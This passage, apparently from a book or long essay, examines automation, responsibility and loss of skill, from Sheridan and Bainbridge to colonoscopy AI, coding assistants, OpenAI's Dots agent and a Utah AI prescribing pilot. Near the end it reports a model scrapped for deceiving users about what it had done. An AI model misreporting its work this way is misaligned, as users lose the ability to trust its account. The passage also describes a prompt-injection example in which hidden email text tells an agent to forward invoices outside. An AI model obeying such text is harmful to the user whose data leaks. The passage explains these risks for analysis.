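Sheridan stated his other claim most directly in the Kyoto paper he wrote with Vámos and Aida. In a passage Cummings quotes, they warned that users might feel that "the machine is in complete control" and disclaim accountability for errors. In 1996 Sheridan still worried about people "blissfully trusting the technology and abandoning responsibility for one's own actions". Cummings described this as one of the few discussions of automation and moral responsibility in the technical literature.

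In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested the related idea that automation weakens people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event by one's own action. They asked participants about this feeling directly and also measured it indirectly, using an effect called intentional binding. When people act deliberately, the result seems to come sooner than it does after a similar movement they did not choose to make. A longer estimate of the delay between action and result therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency.

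Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised one in a simulator. In each trial another aircraft appeared on their flight path, and the computer marked it with a red circle. What happened next depended on the level of automation:

- With the least automation, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to put it into effect.
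- With a little more, the computer chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
- With more again, the computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- With full automation, the computer did everything while the participant watched.

A message reported whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. It came 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. They did nine trials at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

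With each increase in automation, participants estimated longer delays and rated their own causal role lower. Both effects were large. Partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with the level of automation after excluding variation explained by other parts of the design, was 0.69 for the time estimates and 0.79 for the ratings.

The two measures were also strongly correlated within each person, with an average correlation of -0.84. Any two measures that change fairly steadily over four steps will correlate strongly, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. At the shortest delay, the level of automation did not significantly affect the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding works only within a range of delays that suits the task, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

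At the three lower levels of automation, participants pressed the same button and waited for the same kind of message, yet their sense of agency was weaker when the computer had done more of the work beforehand. On Sheridan's ten-rung scale, pressing the button for a heading that the computer has chosen and set resembles the fifth rung, where the computer acts if a person approves. Someone in that position may feel like a minor cause of what happens, even though it requires their approval.

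This was a small experiment with novices and imaginary collisions. Under full automation, participants had no button to press, so they had to time the delay from a light and a sound. A larger problem for Sheridan's claim is that a weak sense of agency may be accurate. The participants who only watched had not caused the manoeuvre, so they were right to give themselves a low rating, and they did not abandon any responsibility by doing so.

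Feeling responsible also differs from being answerable. A person is answerable when others are entitled to demand an explanation and perhaps impose a penalty. An airline captain may feel no agency while the autopilot flies, but still has to account for the flight. A drone operator may feel guilty about a bystander whom nobody could have seen, though an inquiry might rightly clear him.

Holding people accountable can improve their behaviour whatever they feel. Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who required people to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. These people made fewer mistakes caused by relying on the computer, whether missing a problem or following bad advice, and they performed better overall. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 39 of 40 people followed incorrect computer advice that they could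 have checked against other information.

### Advice that becomes a decision

Computers may also weaken people's sense of responsibility by seeming partly responsible themselves. Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students, and according to Cummings the results suggested that even experienced computer users hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. However, the sample was small and narrow, and a student who partly blames the computer may also blame the programmer.

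Cummings's example from aviation is easier to connect with behaviour. Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that automation can look like an independent agent when it has a lot of authority and gives little feedback. Airline pilots asked about their flight management system, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" These are sensible questions, but pilots who get used to not knowing the answers may come to feel that they are not responsible for what the system does.

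A computer's advice can also gain authority by usually being right. For this reason, doctors might come to follow the prognostic system APACHE by default. It predicts outcomes well for groups of patients, but it cannot determine what will happen to any one of them. If 95 of every 100 patients with a certain score die, the score does not show which five will live, so a doctor still has to examine the patient for whatever the score has left out.

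The system's designers wanted doctors who were considering withdrawing life support to use it only for consultation. Cummings feared that overworked staff would rely on it more than that. Doctors might then have to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with it. At that point the computer would be deciding in practice, though a doctor would still sign the form and could tell the family, or himself, that the computer had made the choice.

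Cummings presents this as a danger and cites no hospital where it happened. But a doctor who ignores an accurate prognosis in order to feel fully responsible may put a dying patient through weeks of useless treatment. The Skitka experiment suggests that a better safeguard is to ask doctors for their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the computer.

### Who should answer for the harm

When a computer contributes to a death, it can be hard to find anyone who will answer for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in the 1990s, and Cummings listed them for her students. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients lethal doses between 1985 and 1987, helps explain them. If a technician entered the wrong data and then corrected it, the screen could look right while the machine delivered far too much radiation. The only sign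 of trouble was an obscure message, "Malfunction 54".

Nissenbaum called one barrier the problem of many hands, which is close to the diffusion of responsibility on Sheridan's list. Another barrier is the habit of regarding software bugs as inevitable, which keeps people from asking who should have found them. A third is the use of the computer as a scapegoat, since "the computer made a mistake" sounds like a complete explanation. The last is ownership without liability, where a company claims all the rights of ownership over its software but disclaims responsibility for the damage the software does.

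These barriers make it harder to find the people who are answerable, but such people may still exist. People decided how to test the Therac-25 and judged "Malfunction 54" to be an adequate warning. Nissenbaum thought that clearer standards of care and stricter legal liability could remove much of the difficulty.

In a 2004 article, "The responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument about machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. But a learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it learns in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that some of the harm such machines do could not fairly be blamed on anyone. Society would have to either give them up, which he thought unrealistic,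 or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that Matthias and others had exaggerated the machines' independence. People start and supervise a self-driving car or a military robot, and can change or withdraw it, so it is better to think of the person and the machine as collaborators, with the person in charge. Similarly, a commander is responsible for how he directs a subordinate, even though he cannot predict everything the subordinate will do.

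Nyholm's reply works well when people can actually supervise the machines, but less well when one person has to watch fifty of them or has two seconds to stop one. Even then, someone chose to use an unpredictable machine with so little supervision, and can answer for that choice. Matthias may therefore be right that nobody deserves blame for a particular unforeseeable action, while the people who exposed others to the risk still owe an explanation.

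The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that blame for accidents with automated systems would fall on the wrong person. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), she compared the human operator of such a system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. After an accident the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her cases included Three Mile Island, where the control room had misled the operators.

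The US Army's Patriot missile system illustrates the danger. During the Iraq war it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings reports that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and too little training to do so. Formally, they had the power to prevent the deaths and damage. But they met neither of the conditions for responsibility that Martin and colleagues proposed, because they lacked the knowledge to judge the computer's solution and had very little real authority over it in ten seconds. An inquiry that considered only their failure to veto would have made them a crumple zone.

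Elish's argument is a reason to find out what an operator could have known and done before deciding how much blame is fair. It does not excuse every operator. Some have good information and enough time but are careless, and an employer could hardly run a safe system if operators were never held responsible.

### Asiana 214, mode by mode

The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013, which killed three passengers, is a hard case of this kind. In 2014, Sheridan recounted it by quoting the accident report, which traces a series of changes in mode, the setting that determines the goal of the automatic equipment.

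The pilot flying the aircraft wanted it to descend faster to reach the correct approach path. He selected a mode called "flight level change speed", which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot put it into a climb.

The pilot responded by disconnecting the autopilot and moving the thrust levers to idle. As a side effect, this switched the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls airspeed. He then pushed the nose down to descend faster.

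The pilot flying, a second pilot monitoring him, and an observer were in the cockpit, but none of them noticed the change to HOLD. The aircraft sank too low and then lost speed, with its engines still at idle. At 100 feet the crew tried to abandon the landing, but it was too late, and the main landing gear and rear fuselage hit the seawall in front of the runway.

Neither of Sheridan's two claims explains this well. The pilots were on board, so distance could not have dulled their concern for the consequences, and there is no sign that they had stopped regarding the flight as their responsibility. They seem to have relied on the automatic throttle to control the airspeed after it had stopped doing so, and nobody was controlling it for the last part of the approach.

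The accident report blamed expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Sheridan accepted that one answer was more training in the throttle's modes and closer adherence to standard procedures. But he asked whether some systems have too many modes for busy people to understand and use with confidence, especially modes they rarely need. If so, training alone would leave the crew to make up for a fault in the design. The pilots could have read the airspeed on their instruments, so it seems fair to hold both them and the designers partly responsible.

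Sheridan's practical advice was for the people at the controls. He said they should learn the logic by which the automation changes mode, and complain if it is impossible to understand or the training is inadequate. They should also know how to take back manual control and how long this takes. The advice is sound, but pilots who complain have no power to redesign the throttle themselves.

He added that pilots and controllers are responsible for setting the mode. His own example fits this poorly, because the pilot moved the levers to reduce thrust and probably did not know that he was also choosing a mode.

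Sheridan's call for clear guidelines on authority and responsibility has some force here. Aviation already had a general rule that gives the captain final authority over the aircraft and responsibility for its operation. That rule settles who is responsible after an accident, but it doesn't help a crew work out whether a pilot or the automatic throttle is controlling the speed at 500 feet. A more useful guideline might require the automatic throttle to keep controlling airspeed until a pilot confirms that he has taken over. The manufacturer would then be responsible for how the throttle controlled the speed until that point, and the pilot would be responsible for the speed afterward.

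## Loss of skill, from plant operators in 1983 to users of AI in 2026

Sheridan's advice that pilots should know how to take back manual control helps only pilots who can still fly well by hand. Both of his lists of harms included deskilling, but the word covers at least three different things.

Suppose a firm buys a computer to do its accounts. A bookkeeper who stops adding up columns of figures may find that her skill slowly decays through disuse. Her apprentice, who has always used the computer, has no such skill to lose, but he may never learn to notice when a total looks wrong. The firm may also remove arithmetic from the job, so that it needs less skill, and pay the next person less, even if the bookkeeper can still add as well as ever.

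Researchers need different evidence for each of these. To detect decay, they must test the same people before and after the machine arrives. To find out whether newcomers are failing to learn, they must compare people trained with the machine to people trained without it. A redesigned job is easier to recognise, because the employer has changed people's tasks. Zuboff's bill collectors, for example, no longer chose which accounts to pursue, but they probably still knew how to persuade people to pay.

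### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in 1983 how automation could weaken an operator's skill and prevent a successor from acquiring it. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of the plant as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

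Taking over from the computer requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Much of the difference is knowing how far to move a control and when, and this knowledge is especially likely to fade without practice. An operator who was once good may therefore be a novice again after a long period of watching. If he takes over and the temperature starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has overcorrected.

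The operator also tends to take over when the automatic system has failed, usually because something is wrong with the process, so he may need to do things he rarely does. He then needs more skill than someone running a manual plant on an ordinary day, but has had less practice.

His knowledge of the plant has the same problem. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought that operators who learned the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, would not understand or remember much of it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, experience that the next generation of operators would not have.

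Even a well-practiced expert would lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in at once has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

Monitoring does little to keep an operator's knowledge fresh, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. Employers sometimes make operators keep a log, as at one of the mills Zuboff studied, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Monitoring also gives the operator little chance to try something and see what happens, which is how he first learned about the process.

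The computer may also take more factors into account than any person could, and do it faster. The operator then cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is strange to rely on human judgement to catch the computer's mistakes.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her argument applies less to a plant where alarms go off throughout the day, because its operators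 get plenty of practice.

Sheridan had linked deskilling with a loss of identity, which harms the worker. Bainbridge showed that deskilling could also endanger everyone who depends on the plant, even if the operator doesn't mind it. She also addressed identity, noting that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. Without that confidence, she wrote, the job is "very boring but very responsible", and gives them no opportunity to develop the abilities that the responsibility requires. Skill also gives workers status, and she observed that deskilled workers may insist on high pay as the last remaining sign of it.

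Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This gave the operators the hands-on practice that she recommended, though the managers may have regarded it as indiscipline.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

Colonoscopy is one of the few tasks for which researchers have measured people's unaided performance before and after AI was introduced. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

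Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, whether an examination used AI depended on its date. In the three months before the centres had AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 per cent. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

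With the AI on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, not significantly different from the doctors' rate before they had it. If AI did cause the fall, these patients got no clear benefit in return.

The cause of the fall is uncertain. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a lucky period. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

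Even if AI was the cause, disuse is a poor explanation. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and were still doing nearly as many examinations without AI as before, so their skill would hardly have decayed in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the problem is closer to what Sheridan called abandonment of responsibility than to a loss of skill, and extra practice might not fix it.

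*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study. A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed a single hospital, with AI in half of its examination rooms, from 2021 to 2023. It compared 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, after matching similar patients, and found no decline in detection without AI. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved even without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

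This result is reassuring but limited. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the findings but notes that the system's developers were among the researchers and that none of the doctors were beginners. The editorial also attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

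The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) reanalyses the Japanese figures and raises a more troubling objection. Doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The patients were matched rather than randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. But if the letter is right, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady or rise while the examinations became less useful, and neither study's main measure would show this.

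### Programmers learning something new

The doctors in these studies already had the skill, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire a new skill when AI can do the work for them. Their experiment came from Anthropic, which makes AI models. They randomly split 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. One group had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

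The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 points on a scale of 100, and was not significantly faster. The score gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors), probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors. The typical member of that group ran into three, compared with one in the AI group, and had to understand how Trio worked to fix some of them.

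Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
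| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people with the lowest scores were also the slowest, so they learned less without saving any time. The people with the highest scores let the AI write their code, much as the fastest group did, but then worked to understand it. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so someone who asks good questions might have scored well anyway.

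The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and the programmers earned a flat fee and did not need Trio afterwards. An employee who expected to use it for years would have more reason to learn it. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* calls them "mostly junior". The result therefore concerns experienced people learning something unfamiliar, and may not apply to a student learning to program.

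For students, learning with AI seems to have an average effect close to zero on exam performance without it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 participants. It measured the effect in standard deviations so that results from different exams could be compared. Students who had learned with AI did 0.76 standard deviations better when they could also use it in the exam. When they could not, they did 0.06 worse, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 0.36 worse to 0.24 better, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

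An average can hide large differences between ways of using AI. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a study by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people who used it with structured support. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77 per cent of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39 per cent of the group that had structured support.

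Effort may explain why some people learn and others don't. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Confidence and critical thinking were both self-reported in a single survey, so the results cannot show that AI weakened anyone's ability to think. It may also be sensible to put less effort into checking an AI that does a particular task well.

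Maier and colleagues expect programmers to spend less time writing code and more time reviewing what AI has written. Redesigning the job this way would reduce the skill it requires only in writing code. Programmers would need more skill at reading code and finding faults, and debugging was where Shen and Tamkin's AI group had fallen furthest behind. Bainbridge's operators were in much the same position, since automation had taken away their practice but still left them to handle the hard cases.

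### When AI use raises skill

Some people do become more skilled with AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment with 12 trainee radiologists learning to read breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The exact figures mean little with only 12 people in three groups, but studying alone is a fair comparison for a hospital that has no expert available to teach.

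Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, collects evidence from other kinds of work. In a three-month trial with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their results were more often either good or poor. Perhaps some had learned from the AI while others had let it do their thinking. At one call centre, staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it, although some of the improvement could be due to ordinary experience.

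The tool's design also affects how much skill users lose. In a high-school mathematics trial that Yao also reports, pupils with a standard version of ChatGPT got 48 per cent higher grades on practice problems, but 17 per cent lower grades in an exam without it. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades and did not lower exam grades. An AI company could therefore prevent some loss of skill by withholding answers, although an adult with a deadline might switch to a tool that provides them.

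Yao's own study covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming and enter contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users with stronger traces gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6 per cent of the average gain. The link was weaker and not statistically significant among people who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. At the main university competition, newer contestants whose practice showed a larger increase in these traces even tended to be on higher-scoring teams.

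In Yao's interpretation, the qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI practise for them and admit those who use it to practise better. That is plausible, but the measure is indirect, because a programmer who is simply improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt.

### Mathematics and the value of understanding

A patient mostly wants the doctor to find the adenoma, and cares less about whether the doctor could have found it alone. Mathematics is different because understanding is part of the goal. A proof establishes that a theorem is true, but it can also show people why, and its ideas may help them with other problems. If an AI produces a correct proof that nobody understands, mathematicians know that the theorem is true but not why. The AI can explain its proof, but somebody still has to work to follow the explanation.

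People usually develop this kind of understanding over years as graduate students and junior researchers, partly by getting stuck on problems and working out why. A student who hands the hard steps to an AI could finish with a correct thesis but much less of that understanding, and so have less to pass on to later students.

A university can still check what its students understand. Yao reports that a 2026 MIT committee on AI in teaching suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment bans it. A student who let AI find a proof but then worked hard to understand it should do well in such an assessment, and nobody would have to detect whether the student used AI on the homework.

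Research is harder to check this way, because finding a new theorem may take years and can't be repeated in an exam. Colleagues could instead question the author about the proof, but that would take up their time, and they would have to understand the proof well enough to ask good questions.

### If the machine is dependable

Losing a skill may do no harm if the machine is dependable. Most people who gave up long division for a calculator have not suffered for it. There is evidence for this view even in colonoscopy. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 examinations at US Veterans Health Administration facilities. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent where doctors had access to AI, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at facilities without it. If AI is always available and helps doctors find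 more dangerous growths, a clinic's patients may be better off even if its doctors would do worse alone.

But a machine can be dependable at one task and not at another. If the letter about the Japanese study is right, AI could reliably help doctors find small adenomas while making them more likely to miss cancers. Someone has to notice those misses, which is hard because the bowel appears healthy when both the doctor and the AI have overlooked a growth. The clinic could follow its patients for years to see who develops cancer, which does not require every doctor to keep the old skill. Until those results came in, though, it would depend on doctors who could see what the AI had missed.

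Yao argues that routine loss of skill does harm on the hardest tasks, while accepting that it looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. In one experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it. Later models can probably do that task, but the problem remains for any task at the edge of what an AI can do, because a person who never learned the subject will struggle to tell where that edge is.

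The reply also assumes that the skill was only a means to something else. Most people see long division that way, but most mathematicians also value mathematics for its own sake. Bainbridge's night-shift operators may have felt the same about their skill, since they apparently preferred to run the plant themselves even though the automatic system worked.

How much a loss of skill affects safety depends largely on what happens when the machine stops. Bainbridge thought the straightforward answer was to shut a process down automatically when this is simple and cheap. A routine colonoscopy can usually wait until someone has repaired the AI, so a clinic could manage without doctors who are good at working without it. Pilots need to keep their skills because they might have to fly the aircraft themselves if the automation fails in flight.

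Skill is also of little use if the failure is too fast. Some faults in a nuclear reactor develop within seconds and without warning, so even a fully practised operator could not work out what was happening. Bainbridge held that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that the process should not be built if nobody can build that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

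## Responsibility and human control when AI agents carry out the task

The operator of the SUPERMAN arm had to program every step of taking off a nut. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using software, accounts or other tools. Its user only has to state the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps. The agent therefore does most of the planning and nearly all of the programming that Sheridan assigned to the human supervisor.

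AI agents also change the typical mistake. Wiener worried about machines that do exactly what people tell them. An agent is less literal, but it has to guess what the user leaves out. If someone asks it to sort out an internet bill that has gone up, it could reasonably dispute the charge, switch to a cheaper company or cancel the contract.

The supervisors Sheridan wrote about were mostly trained, as pilots and plant operators are, but almost any adult with a subscription can supervise a consumer agent. The journalist Sabrina Ortiz had long been sceptical of agents when she tried Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. She didn't have to be taught what a dot might get wrong before she tapped a tab on a phone, set one up and soon received observations that "honestly amazed me" (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

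### What a user of Dots sees and approves

A dot, OpenAI's personal AI agent, has its own computer and keeps working between conversations. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that it can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using a dot to delegating to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

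In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user never asked for a refund, so the dot came up with the goal as well as the steps. She can refuse, but to check that the request is justified she would have to read the policy herself, which is the work the dot was supposed to save her.

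How much the user decides depends on the action. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide from a security website, OpenAI has the user approve a saved login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. Users have to carry out the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, themselves. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment system for agents, need a separate approval each time. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as a fingerprint scan.

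A single dot therefore works at several of the levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank described in 1978.

| Action | The user's part | Nearest level of the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a password or transferring money | Takes over and does it | 1 |
| Buying something through ChatGPT Wallet | Checks the details and approves | 5 |
| Signing in to a website | Approves the login, which lasts for the session | 5 |
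| Routine steps on a site where the dot is already signed in | Can look at a list of what the dot has done | 7 or 8, depending on whether the dot reports the step |

Approving a purchase is much more specific than approving a login. Someone who lets a dot into her email to find a receipt gives it access to the whole mailbox, and she relies on other safeguards to limit what it does there. The safeguards listed in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) include custom rules, which users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts.

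For routine steps, the user learns what the dot is doing mainly from an activity view, where she can also stop or redirect its tasks. Xcelcor recommends opening it once a week. That might be often enough to notice that a dot has misunderstood a long project, but it is too late to stop an email the dot sent days earlier.

The user also needs an accurate record of what the agent did. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a report in the technology newsletter Platformer, OpenAI announced the day before it launched Dots that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. For Dots, OpenAI used an earlier model that it considered much better aligned. The episode is evidence that testing can catch a dishonest model, but it also shows why a log that the software keeps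 automatically is safer than the agent's own account of its work.

Sheridan listed familiarity among his conditions for trusting a machine, and Dots makes it hard for users to gain that familiarity. OpenAI now sends different tasks to different models, so a user who has learned one model's weaknesses may be supervising another the next day. She also cannot inspect the individual memories a dot has about her, although they may affect what it does. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "an extension of you", almost the opposite of the "alien being" that Sheridan saw in automation in 2014. A dot could easily feel like an extension of its user and still be as hard to understand as the systems Sheridan had in mind.

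### Who answers for what a dot does

OpenAI's *Service terms* make users responsible for the actions dots take on their behalf and for the content dots share. Users must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including reviewing actions and communications. If a dot buys the wrong thing, the user has to notice the error and promptly raise it with the bank or payment provider.

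Much of this is reasonable. A user decides which accounts to connect, and someone who lets a dot write to her clients without checking the messages should apologise if it insults one of them. Card payments also keep their usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item.

It is harder to defend when a stranger has tampered with the instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides commands for the agent in a web page, email or document. For example, a user might ask her dot to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain hidden text telling it to forward her invoices to an outside address. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

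This user meets only one of Martin and colleagues' two conditions for responsibility. She has the authority, since she could have kept the dot out of her email, but not the knowledge, because she has no practical way to tell that one message is a trap. She could check everything the dot does there, but would then save very little time. OpenAI built the defences and is in a much better position to know how often they fail, so it should answer for at least part of the harm. If everyone blamed the user because she had agreed to the terms, she would be what Elish called a moral crumple zone. A court might not enforce the terms so strictly, because many countries limit how far a company can pass its responsibilities to consumers.

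Users will probably become less involved in purchases. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to hand purchases over entirely to AI agents, with limits on spending, categories or time periods. A limit of $200 a month would cap the loss from a bad decision, but the user would no longer see each decision before the money was spent.

### A prescription in three stages

A medical trial in Utah shows more clearly how control moves from one level of automation to another. In October 2026, the state let an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. The trial lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Supervision loosens in three stages, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

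Suppose a patient has told the system she is pregnant, but it fails to account for this and selects a cream that doctors avoid in pregnancy. If she is among the first 100 patients, a physician must approve the prescription before she gets it, and so can prevent the error. This approval requirement corresponds to the fifth level of the 1978 scale.

From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews each decision after the system has made it, which is close to the seventh level. The physician can tell her to stop using the cream but cannot stop the system from prescribing it. A pharmacist might still catch the mistake, or the patient might read the leaflet, but neither is part of the physician's review.

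After the 500th patient, the physician checks only a weekly sample. This arrangement has no exact place on the scale, because the physician hears about only some cases. If the patient is not in the sample, the physician will probably never learn about her unless she complains.

Checking a sample of cases is better for finding faults in the system than for protecting a particular patient. If the system made a mistake with one patient in 50 and the physician checked 20 cases a week, the sample would contain no mistakes in about two weeks out of three. Over four weeks, the physician would have about an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The company could then correct the fault, but some patients would already have received the wrong cream.

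Rare errors could get through all three stages. If an error affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that it will affect none of the first 500. The physician could then review all 500 cases perfectly and still have no warning of the error.

These calculations also assume that the physician recognises each mistake, which may be optimistic. A physician who has approved 60 sensible prescriptions in a row may look less carefully at the next one, as Cummings feared doctors would with APACHE. For a mild skin treatment, gradually loosening the physician's review still seems a reasonable way to learn whether the system works. But once the physician no longer reviews prescriptions beforehand, the company and the state should answer for most of the errors, because they decided that nobody would check first.

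### How closely people watch

Programmers began supervising agents earlier than most people, and their habits suggest how supervision changes with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

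Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newer users, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, which suggests that they hadn't abandoned responsibility. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for signs of trouble, much as Sheridan's supervisors did. However, the people who reached 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start, and the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

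Programmers are also a favourable case because they can read the agent's code, test it and usually undo a bad change. Someone whose dot negotiates with a landlord may have no similar way to check its work, and can't take back what it has already agreed to.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

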